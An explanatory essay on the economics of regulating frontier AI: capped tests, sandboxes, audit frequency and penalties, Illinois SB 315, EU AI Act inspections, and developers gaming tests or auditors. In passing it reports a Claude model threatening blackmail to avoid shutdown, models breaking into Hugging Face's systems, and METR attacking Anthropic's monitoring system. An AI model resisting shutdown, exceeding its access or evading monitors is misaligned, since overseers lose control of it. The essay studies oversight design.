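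A tax on expected harm still leads to the right decision in the second period, because the developer earns nothing from a model that the regulator would reject. But in the first period, the developer pays 10 per test user instead of 50. Testing then costs the developer nothing, so it tests on at least the 100 people needed for certainty. A test on 100 people costs society 4,000 and is worth 4,000, so the entire gain disappears. The cap avoids these problems because it does not rely on collecting money.

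If the first release is irreversible, a test has no value, since the regulator can't act on the results. The best policy is to allow a release only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, given current information. In the example, this means a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversibility as a special case in which the second period has no weight.

For AI, the important distinction is whether the test is reversible. A developer can shut down a model it tests as an online service, but it can't recall published weights. It could test the model online before deciding whether to publish the weights, although the test might miss harms that arise only once people can modify the model.

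Also, a cap on users limits harm only if the harm grows with the number of users. OpenAI had not yet released the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. To limit that kind of risk, the regulator would have to restrict what the model can reach during the test, such as networks, tools and credentials.

### What the first-best result depends on

Whether a capped test reaches the first-best depends on whose beliefs the regulator uses to judge the outcome, and Guerreiro and colleagues use society's. The table below compares the capped test with full liability for an optimistic developer that can pay for all the harm. It shows the average total benefit over both periods, depending on whose estimate of the risk is correct.

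| Policy | Regulator is right (50% chance of high harm) | Developer is right (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, so the developer releases at once | −36,000 | 10,800 |
| Test on 25 people, then the regulator decides | 1,000 | 3,880 |

If the developer is right, the cap leaves society worse off by almost 7,000, mainly because the small test often produces no information and the regulator then bans a model that is probably safe. But the regulator doesn't need to be exactly right for the cap to be worthwhile, because the capped test does better whenever the true chance of high harm is above about 12 percent.

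The result is also consistent with the Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem, which concerns a developer with information that would change what the regulator wants to do. In this model, the developer's belief affects only its own behaviour, and the regulator would make the same decision if it knew the belief. The model is therefore of little use for understanding a developer that is optimistic because it has run evaluations the regulator hasn't seen.

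Guerreiro and colleagues write that their central problem is not how to extract hidden information. They say liability works well if developers know substantially more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They see this as a possible reason why the United States has relied on liability while Europe has moved towards bans and testing before release. Their conclusion has changed since a 2023 version of the paper, in which Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro found that neither approval nor liability was enough alone, and recommended mandatory testing combined with liability when tests were cheap.

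Frontier AI developers know things that regulators don't, which favours liability, but they may be unable to pay for the worst harms, which favours approval. A developer with good evidence can reduce this conflict by showing that evidence to the regulator before the regulator sets the cap.

The other important assumption is that everyone sees the test results. If only the developer saw them, it would report a harm of 2 after every successful test. If the regulator believed the report, it would approve a model with an expected loss of 40,000. If the regulator expected the developer to report this way, the test would be useless, and it would ban the model from the start and lose the gain of 1,000. The policy therefore needs tests that the developer can't manipulate and outside access to their results.

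### When the developer learns in private

A developer also learns about a model while building it, and the regulator may not know what the developer is learning or how fast. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) look for rules that make the worst-case outcome as good as possible across everything the developer might learn. They recommend an *adaptive sandbox*, which puts no tax on additional development up to a hard limit and moves that limit over time.

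The 2024 version of their paper explains why the rule is so simple. Development is irreversible, and the developer always wants at least as much of it as the regulator would with the same information. So if the developer becomes pessimistic enough to stop before the limit, the regulator would want it to stop too. A tax or subsidy on each step could distort that decision, so the rule includes neither below the limit. The regulator can still charge a fixed fee for taking part, since that doesn't affect when the developer stops.

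The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*. Suppose another step of development gains 1 for both the developer and society if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the developer loses 1 and society loses 9. The developer continues as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50 percent, but the expected result for society is negative whenever that chance is above 10 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 40 percent therefore continues, although the step has an expected loss of 3 for society.

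This can go on for a long time if the harm would come as a single disaster. Each month without one makes the developer a little more confident, but perhaps never enough to satisfy the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under many other rules, such as a constant tax on development, the worst case is similar and the possible loss is unbounded. The developer's willingness to continue also depends on what it expects to learn next, so a regulator that doesn't know what the developer expects can't calculate the right tax.

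The limit moves only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A developer that has privately learned that its technology is safe must still stop at the limit until evidence persuades the regulator to raise it. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that regulators need their own expertise, since a regulator that learns slowly will hold back safe technology as well as dangerous technology. In the 2025 version, they add that the adaptive sandbox is the only such robust rule that a regulator can carry out without committing in advance, which matters because governments often change their minds.

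Koh and Sanguanmoo don't consider liability after the fact, so their result does not show that a sandbox is better than making a solvent developer pay for harm. Their result is also about the worst case, so a regulator with a good idea of how developers learn might do better on average with another rule.

### Competition and what firms tell the regulator

A regulator that cannot see what developers have learned might ask them. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) studies a regulator deciding whether to approve an innovation when only the firms developing it know how much harm it might do. They find that competition makes it harder for the regulator to get this information from the firms. As the number of firms and the expected benefit of the innovation grow, firms become less likely to persuade the regulator to approve it.

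Callander and Li present this as a reversal of Kenneth Arrow's *replacement effect*. Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm, because part of the profit from its new product replaces profit from its old one. The same weak incentive could make a monopolist's request for approval more believable.

For example, suppose a new AI model would earn its developer 10 and replace an old model that earns 8. Releasing the new model would also cost the developer 1 in damages and lost reputation if the model is safe, and 3 if it is dangerous. The developer gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 1 from releasing a dangerous one, so it asks for approval only if the model is safe. If competition has reduced its profit from the old model to 2, the developer gains 7 from releasing a safe model and 5 from releasing a dangerous one. It then asks for approval in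 both cases, so the regulator can't infer from the request whether the model is safe.

If this applies to frontier AI, a regulator should trust developers' own safety claims less when several companies are racing to release similar models, so it would have to rely more on evidence it can check. But competition may also help in ways this example leaves out, for instance if rivals point out flaws in each other's models.

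### Regulatory sandboxes in practice

Governments already run programmes called regulatory sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) traces them to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which introduced one for financial technology in 2016. More than 70 jurisdictions had adopted them by the early 2020s. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, where companies can develop, train and test systems under supervision for a limited time. In May 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reported that the European Commission was still working out the details, having opened a consultation on common rules in December 2025.

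These programmes are voluntary, unlike the sandboxes in the models. The AI Act permits but does not require companies to use its sandboxes, and companies can use the resulting documentation when dealing with regulators. In the models, every developer with a sufficiently risky product is subject to the limit. A voluntary programme is most attractive to developers that expect to do well in it, while an optimistic developer with a dangerous AI model may prefer to release it by another route. Guerreiro and colleagues' result therefore supports a mandatory cap backed by the power to order withdrawal, but gives little support to a voluntary programme.

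It is unclear whether financial sandboxes protect the public. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews their first decade and finds little evidence on whether their usual combination of looser rules and official guidance is good policy. The available studies suggest that sandboxes benefit the companies that take part, but don't show whether regulators made better decisions afterwards or whether the new products benefited anyone else.

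## How often to audit and how large the penalty must be

A capped test protects the public only if the developer can't misreport its results, but checking every report in depth would be expensive. Tax authorities have a similar problem, so they accept most returns as filed, audit a few and penalize the people they catch. Economists call this approach *costly verification*, because the authority can learn whether a report is true only through an audit that uses resources.

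### The basic condition

Suppose a developer knows that its model is dangerous. If it admits this, it can't release the model and earns nothing. If it falsely reports that the model is safe, it gains *G*. The regulator audits each "safe" report with probability *p*, and an audit detects a false report with probability *d*. A caught developer loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. The chance of getting caught is *pd*, so the lie is worth on average

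(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdF*.

The regulator deters the lie if this is zero or less, which requires

*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

In the release example, *G* is 10. If audits catch every false report, the regulator must audit half of all "safe" reports to deter lying when the penalty is 10, but only a tenth when it is 90. If the penalty is 10 and an audit catches only 40 percent of false reports, perhaps because the developer has prepared for it, even auditing every report does not deter lying. A developer that lies then has a 60 percent chance of keeping 10 and a 40 percent chance of paying 10, for an average gain of 2.

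| Share of reports audited | Penalty needed, perfect audit | Penalty needed, audit detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 10% | 90 | 240 |

Auditing a random share of developers, rather than all of them, saves money. With the liability track closed, Fryer's menu had an average value of 2.75, because the regulator audited every developer on the audit track at a cost of 1 each. Auditing half of these developers, with a penalty of 10, raises the average to 2.875. Auditing a tenth of them, with a penalty of 90, raises it to 2.975, almost the first-best of 3.

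One approach is to make the penalty as large as possible and audit very rarely, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. It is limited by what the developer can pay and by audit errors. Suppose an audit detects half of false reports but also wrongly condemns 5 percent of honest ones. With a penalty of 10, the regulator must audit everyone to deter false reports, and an honest developer has a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 (its gain of 10 plus the penalty). With a penalty of 90, the regulator needs to audit only a fifth of reports, and an honest developer has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100. The average loss is 1 in both cases, but a company with assets of 50 would survive only the smaller penalty.

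### Which reports to check

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies an entrepreneur whose profit an investor can observe only by paying for an audit. If the investor must decide in advance which reports to always check, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The entrepreneur owes a fixed repayment, and the investor checks the books only if the entrepreneur claims to be unable to pay. For AI, this means a regulator should check claims that a model is safe and need not check a developer's admission that its model is dangerous.

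David Baron and David Besanko (1984) applied the idea to regulated firms in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*. A firm such as an electricity company reports its expected costs, and the regulator sets a price and may later audit the actual costs. The regulator does best to audit only firms that report high costs, and to fine them if their actual costs are low. Because luck also affects costs, some honest firms are fined, and the regulator must let firms earn enough to make up for this risk. AI developers would need similar compensation for false alarms, or those with safe but less profitable models might not apply for release.

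In Townsend's debt contract, the investor either always checks a report or never does. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that random checks are generally better, and that people whose audits confirm their reports should get a reward. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a lie that escapes an audit, audits are perfect, and a caught developer can pay at most 10 in total. The regulator charges a fee of 2 for every "safe" report and pays 4.5 to each developer whose audit confirms its report. An honest developer gets its fee back on average, while a liar that escapes an audit keeps 8 instead of 10, so the regulator needs to audit 44 percent of reports instead of 50 percent. This works less well if audits are unreliable, because liars who pass an audit also collect the reward.

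### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell asked how much to reduce the fine for offenders who report themselves. Suppose a developer has broken a safety rule, the regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out, and the fine is 50, so the expected fine is 10. If the regulator charges slightly less than 10 to developers that report themselves, all of them do. A developer deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay almost the same as before, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

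The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate developers that report themselves. If 30 out of 100 developers have broken the rule and report it, the regulator can investigate 20 percent of the other 70, which takes 14 investigations instead of 20. Developers that dislike risk also prefer paying 10 for certain to a 20 percent chance of paying 50.

But the right discount depends on the chance of discovery. If a violation has harmed nobody outside the company, the regulator might have only a 5 percent chance of discovering it. The expected fine is then 2.5, so a developer would rather hide the violation than report it and pay 10. If the regulator lowered the charge to 2.5 for every reported violation, developers would have too little reason to prevent the ones that are easier to discover. The regulator could instead set a larger discount for violations that appear only in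 a developer's own logs.

### Checks without fines

Without a fine, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/*d*, which the regulator can meet only by checking every report with a perfect audit. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman reached a related result in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014). They studied how to give a single good to one of several applicants when payments are impossible and only the applicants know how valuable the good is to them. The good might be a block of government computing time for safety research.

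Under the best rule, the government chooses a favoured applicant and a threshold. Suppose a check costs 1 and the threshold is 6. If every other applicant's claimed value minus the cost of a check is below 6, the favoured applicant gets the computing time without a check. Otherwise, the government checks the applicant for which this difference is highest and gives it the computing time if its claim is true. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because an applicant that wins because of its own claim is always checked.

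This rule relies on auditing before the decision. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* that an audit after the decision allows only a limited punishment, because the winner has already benefited. The same is true of AI releases. If a developer has already earned half of its gain of 10 when it is caught, and the penalty is 10, a regulator with perfect audits must audit 67 percent of reports, compared with 50 percent if it audits before release.

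Dai and colleagues study a planner that repeatedly allocates a resource among applicants. It can audit only after each allocation, can't impose fines and doesn't know how much applicants typically value the resource. It can still punish a liar by treating it less favourably in later rounds. With a rule that adapts to past reports, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. The number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so their bound on audits doubles when the rounds increase from 100 to 10,000. Developers that regularly bring new models to the same regulator also have future approvals to lose. But each developer releases few frontier models, and good decisions later can't make up for a catastrophe in an early round.

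### Inspections and the revenue at stake

*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) combines random inspections with payments. A principal pays a company for a service, and the company can secretly skip a costly safety step. Skipping it may cause an accident. The company is not paid if it has an accident or an inspection reveals that it skipped the step.

Suppose the safety step costs 2 and skipping it creates a 5 percent chance of an accident. If the payment is 10, a careful company keeps 8, while a careless one keeps 9.5 on average if there are no inspections. To make care worthwhile, the principal must inspect with a probability of at least 16 percent. If the payment is 20, about 5 percent is enough, and at 40 the risk of an accident is enough to deter carelessness without inspections. These figures hold the rest of the company's work fixed. When accidents are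 rare enough, even paying the company the full value of its work will not make it careful without inspections.

The principal can therefore replace some inspections with payment. As inspections become more expensive, it conducts fewer and pays more. As the safety step becomes more expensive, it also pays more, but it may inspect more or less often. A regulator doesn't pay AI developers, but it may be able to cut off their sales, in which case a developer that skips a safety step risks losing much more than the step costs.

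Fallah and Jordan also consider a principal with too few inspectors. In their case study, the companies differ only in how expensive they are to inspect, and the principal may concentrate on the cheaper ones and leave many others uninspected. Companies can therefore gain by making themselves more expensive to inspect. An AI regulator with a small staff might similarly inspect the developer with the best-organized logs. Charging developers for their own inspections would reduce this problem.

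### When the auditor is tempted to stop

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator can commit to auditing a certain share of reports. If the threat of an audit works, nobody lies and every audit confirms an honest report. The regulator then has a reason to save money by skipping audits, and developers that expect this start lying again.

Suppose half of all models are dangerous, releasing one causes a net loss of 4, and a perfect audit costs 1. An auditor that can't commit to an audit rate in advance will audit only if at least a quarter of "safe" reports are false, because otherwise an audit prevents too little loss to cover its cost. If fewer are false, it stops auditing and more developers lie. If more are false, it audits every report and developers no longer gain from lying. In equilibrium, a quarter of "safe" reports are false, which means a third of developers with dangerous models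 lie. With a penalty of 10, the auditor checks half of the reports.

Raising the penalty to 90 reduces the share of reports audited to a tenth, but a quarter of reports are still false, because the rate of false reports depends on the auditor's costs and not on the penalty. Developers release dangerous models undetected in 15 percent of all cases, up from about 8 percent. The savings on audits exactly offset the extra harm, so the larger penalty has no net benefit. Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1986) analysed tax audits as a game of this kind.

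Legislators can make the threat of an audit credible by fixing the number of audits in law, or by giving the auditor a budget that it can't spend on anything else. A public lottery to choose which reports to audit would let outsiders see whether the audits take place. The auditor is also less tempted to stop if audits are useful even when nobody lies. For instance, METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring system uncovered flaws that Anthropic did not know about.

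### Whether inspection dates should be predictable

Suppose a developer turns off part of its internal monitoring for three months each year, and an inspector can notice this only while it is happening. An annual inspection on a known date never catches the developer, because it can schedule the shutdown to avoid that date. A single inspection on a random date has a 25 percent chance of catching it, and four have a 68 percent chance. A known date weakens the inspection much less if the evidence lasts, as it does with training records that the developer must keep and can't alter.

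In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz find that fixed inspection dates are best if the inspector only wants up-to-date information, while random dates give the firm better incentives. An inspector that cares about both may need a mix of fixed and random dates. *Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (2023), by Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle, finds that predictable inspections are best if good work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Safety work at an AI developer mainly prevents breakdowns, which favours random dates.

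Random audit dates are more disruptive because staff and computing systems must always be available. A regulator could announce an annual review of documents and add a few unannounced visits to check what the developer does between reviews.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

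The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) entitles the auditor to see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on site and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

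The law sets the audit probability in the basic condition at 100 percent. It is much less demanding on detection, because the auditor checks compliance and does not have to test the model. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects honest developers from penalties for mistakes, but it also makes lies harder to prove.

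A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law doesn't require the developer to give up what it gained, so the condition becomes *p* ≥ *G*/(*dF*). Even a perfect annual audit would deter a first violation only if the developer gained no more than $1 million from it.

Only the developer knows what an early release is worth to it, so comparing that value with a penalty requires assumptions. Suppose a new model brings in 20 percent of a developer's annual revenue, all of it profit. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million then gains about $270,000 for each day it releases early, so it recovers a $1 million penalty in less than four days. A developer with revenue of $20 billion recovers it in about two hours. Costs would reduce these gains, while a lasting lead over competitors would increase them.

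The same limits apply to a developer that never hires an auditor. It could pay $3 million a year instead of being audited, which might cost less than the audit's fees and staff time. Other consequences may matter more. A critical audit report could drive away customers or insurers, and SB 315 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

SB 315 does not discount penalties for developers that report their own violations. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. They have an incentive to comply, because they can be penalized for hiding an incident but not for the act of reporting it. But a report may also reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework, for which it can be fined. A discount of the kind Kaplow and Shavell propose would be useful in that situation.

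### Inspections and fines in the European Union

The European Union relies on inspections it can order when it sees a reason, rather than on an annual audit. Its powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict them and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.

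*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model either because the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The article sets no schedule and doesn't mention random selection.

If the AI Office mainly follows up on suspicious reports, it will do little to deter developers that can make false reports look plausible. Suppose it evaluates 80 percent of suspicious reports but only 5 percent of plausible ones. With a gain of 10 from a false report, a penalty of 90 and perfect evaluations, deterrence requires a 10 percent chance of evaluation, so the rate for plausible reports is too low. Evaluating a random 10 percent of them would meet this requirement. The power to investigate systemic risks may be broad enough to allow this, though the AI Office would still have to commit to it.

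A regulator also needs a source of information to form a suspicion. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had with AI agents and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies do report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

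Once an evaluation begins, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The developer gets some warning, because the Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline for access.

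The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the cap is the 3 percent, or about 11 days of revenue. The Commission must show that the infringement was intentional or negligent, and it sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The article has no explicit discount for self-reporting, but the Commission must take into account commitments made under codes of practice.

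The table shows how often the AI Office would have to evaluate "safe" reports to deter a false one. It uses the same assumptions as for Illinois, but for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, which faces a maximum fine of €600 million.

| Release brought forward by | Assumed gain | Maximum fine only, perfect evaluation | Fine and loss of gain, perfect evaluation | Fine and loss of gain, evaluation detects 40% |
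|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | €333 million | 56% | 36% | 89% |
| Three months | €1 billion | Never enough | 63% | Never enough |

The percentages are the same for any turnover above €500 million, because both the gain and the fine grow with turnover. They would be higher if the Commission imposed less than the maximum fine. Competition can also increase the gain from an early release. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they haven't tested enough.

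The EU can take away a developer's gain from releasing a model early by keeping the model off the market. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that doesn't comply can be fined. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily block a release on preliminary evidence of an infringement. If the model is already out, withdrawing it for as long as it was released early would roughly cancel the gain. A longer withdrawal would act as an additional penalty, which could be far larger than the maximum fine. If a model brings in 20 percent of a developer's revenue, for example, withdrawing it for a year costs the developer 20 percent of its annual turnover.

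A developer that refuses access to its model faces the same maximum fine as one whose evaluation uncovers an infringement. If a developer expects an evaluation to lead to its model being taken off the market for a long time, it may prefer to refuse access and pay the fine. The threat of inspection is therefore much stronger if the Commission is willing to keep a model off the market until the developer grants access.

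## Tests that a developer can prepare for

A developer that knows what an auditor will look for can make a lie harder to detect, and the regulator must then audit more often or impose larger penalties. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for example to keep their test questions from developers.

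### Published tests and secret tests

A published test shows developers which problems to fix, and anyone can repeat or criticize it. But a developer can prepare for the questions without fixing the problem. Suppose a test consists of 200 dangerous requests that a model should refuse. A developer that trains its model on those 200 can get a perfect score, even if the model still answers a third of similar requests that are worded differently. Chowdhury and Kumar warn in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that a leaked test becomes meaningless for this reason. They also describe Devin, a coding agent that did well on a published set of software problems but was uneven and error-prone in hands-on trials. The score was a poor guide to ordinary use, though this doesn't prove that Devin's developer trained it for the test.

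Secret tests are harder to prepare for, but their results are also harder to contest. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) criticized tests for *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known study, a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Most news coverage did not stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. Outsiders can weigh such a result if they know how the researchers obtained it. If a secret test of this kind blocked a release, the developer would struggle to show that the scenario was contrived.

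A secret question may also stay secret only until its first use, because the developer usually runs the model on its own computers and can record what the evaluator asks. Replacements can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who would have to buy unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether models can exploit them. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. The developer might know the flaw after one test.

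AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on embedded evaluators to be transparent about their methods as well as their findings. An evaluator can do this without helping developers prepare if it publishes the questions after the test. It could also deposit a sealed copy beforehand, to prove that it didn't change the questions once it saw the answers. Publication wouldn't work for dangerous questions, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, but a second evaluator could review those in private.

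### Announced and unannounced checks

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares exams to speed checks on a long road. The police can watch only a few stretches. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the fine they expect on average exceeds what they gain by speeding, and nowhere when it doesn't.

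Suppose an AI model could be dangerous in ten areas, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the evaluator has time to test three of them thoroughly. The developer pays a penalty of 10 for each area where the evaluator finds a problem. If the three areas are secret, the average penalty for an unfixed problem is 3, so the developer fixes all ten areas if each fix costs 2 and none if each costs 5. If the evaluator announces the three areas, the developer fixes only those three, whether each fix costs 2 or 5.

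The evaluator can also announce a longer list of areas and secretly choose which ones to test. If the list has five areas, each has a 60 percent chance of being tested, so the developer loses 6 on average for an unfixed problem on the list.

| Cost of fixing each area | Areas fixed if the evaluator announces the three | Areas fixed if it draws three from a list of five | Areas fixed if it draws three from all ten |
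|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated when action is difficult or expensive. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the exam requires. For AI, the best list of what a test might cover gets shorter as fixes become more expensive and longer as penalties rise. Complete secrecy therefore suits a regulator that can impose large penalties, but it may lead developers to fix nothing if the law caps fines at a low level.

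The example assumes that the developer can pass only by fixing the problem. If the evaluator published the questions as well as the areas, a developer might spend 1 on training its model to answer them instead of 5 on a real fix. It is better for the evaluator to announce the areas but keep the questions secret. The evaluator also needs to do some testing outside any list, because new models may have dangers that nobody has anticipated.

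### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

A regulator that sees only a model's answers also has to choose its requirement carefully. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can't look inside a model and judges it by evidence, such as whether the model refuses a request. The provider, the company that offers the model, knows how likely each kind of evidence is. These probabilities are the provider's *evidence distribution*, and the requirement divides all possible distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones.

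The provider decides whether to enter the market. To do so, it pays a fee and chooses a licence from the regulator's menu. Each licence specifies the most the provider can earn for each piece of evidence, up to an overall cap. The menu should meet two goals:

- *Obedience*: a non-compliant provider can't recover its fee on average with any licence, so it stays out.
- *Feasibility*: every compliant provider has at least one licence that earns it more than the fee on average, so it enters.

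Suppose a compliant model must refuse more than 90 percent of dangerous requests, and the fee is 15. The regulator doesn't need to know a model's refusal rate. It makes one dangerous request at random and lets the provider earn 16.67 if the model refuses and nothing if it answers. A provider whose model refuses 95 percent of requests expects to earn 15.83, more than the fee, so it enters, while one whose model refuses 85 percent expects to earn 14.17 and stays out.

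Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can meet both goals if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a *credal set*, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means a provider can't become compliant by switching at random between non-compliant models. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a model that refuses exactly 90 percent of requests counts as non-compliant.

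A provider can meet a requirement by mixing two models that each fail it. Suppose half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless, and the regulator requires a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent. A model that refuses every request fails, and so does one that answers every request. But a provider that tosses a coin for each request to choose between these two models refuses about half of them, so it meets the requirement without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

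No licence can enforce this requirement. Its payment for a refusal can't exceed 15, or the provider that always refuses would enter. Its payment for an answer can't exceed 15 either, or the provider that always answers would enter. A compliant provider that refuses half of requests earns the average of the two payments, which is at most 15, so it can't make a profit.

Making two requests would help if the answers were independent. The licence could then pay only when the model refuses one request and answers the other. This happens 50 percent of the time if the model refuses half of requests, and 48 percent if it refuses 40 percent. But a provider whose model refuses 40 percent of requests could coordinate the answers so that the model refuses exactly one of the two 80 percent of the time.

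Checklists often have the same flaw. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90 percent of requests about cyberattacks and more than 90 percent of requests about biology. One model refuses every cyber request but only 84 percent of biology requests, while another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that switches between them at random refuses 92 percent of each kind and passes. A user who wants help with a weapon can then keep asking until the request reaches the model that is laxer on that topic.

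Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. The regulator can treat every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the example, this means requiring an average refusal rate above 95 percent, which excludes all non-compliant models but also a compliant model that refuses 92 percent of each kind. Or the regulator can replace the checklist with a simpler measure, such as an average refusal rate above 90 percent, which would admit both of the lopsided models.

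They also show how to build licences from ordinary statistical tests. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the regulator can offer 250 to any provider that passes a test, as long as non-compliant providers pass at most 6 percent of the time. A non-compliant provider then expects to earn no more than its fee. The provider has the burden of proving that it complies.

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments:

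- In the first, a provider mixed three prohibited evidence distributions. A regulator that compared the result with each of the three separately granted a licence. A regulator that also prohibited mixtures did not.
- The second used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95 percent of waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often judged by the background. After 300 photographs used to set up the test, the licence of a model trained to avoid this mistake grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.
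- The third simulated a fairness rule under which approval rates for two groups could differ by at most 60 percentage points. The regulator's measure overstated the difference, so some compliant providers near the limit stayed out, and providers took part only once the difference was down to about 45 points.

The experiments support the theory in small, artificial settings, but none tested a frontier model. The scheme also relies on providers knowing their own evidence distribution and caring only about average profit. A developer willing to lose money to gain a lead over its rivals might enter anyway, and the scheme does not physically stop it.

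### Answering the auditor differently from users

Licences work only if the regulator's evidence comes from the same service that customers use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists products that behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use. Some diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them several months after a firmware update, a delay that made the behaviour harder to detect. An AI provider could similarly recognize an auditor's account and send its requests to a more cautious model.

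In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study whether a fairness auditor can detect such manipulation if it already knows some of the right answers. They find that this knowledge must be private, because the provider can easily fool an auditor that relies on a public dataset. Private knowledge limits how much unfairness the provider can hide, but the provider can still hide some.

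Suppose a lender's model approves 40 out of 100 applicants in one group and would have to approve 55 to look fair. It makes 10 mistakes among these applicants, five of them wrongful refusals. The auditor knows which applicants deserve approval but keeps this from the lender. It tolerates up to 16 mistakes, because even a model that hasn't been manipulated can make more mistakes than usual by chance. If the lender approves another 15 applicants at random during the audit, most of them won't deserve it, so the number of mistakes will rise above 20 and the auditor will notice. The lender can add only about 7 approvals this way before it exceeds the limit.

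If the right answers are public, the provider can correct its 10 mistakes, then approve 15 undeserving applicants. It then has 55 approvals and only 15 mistakes, so it passes.

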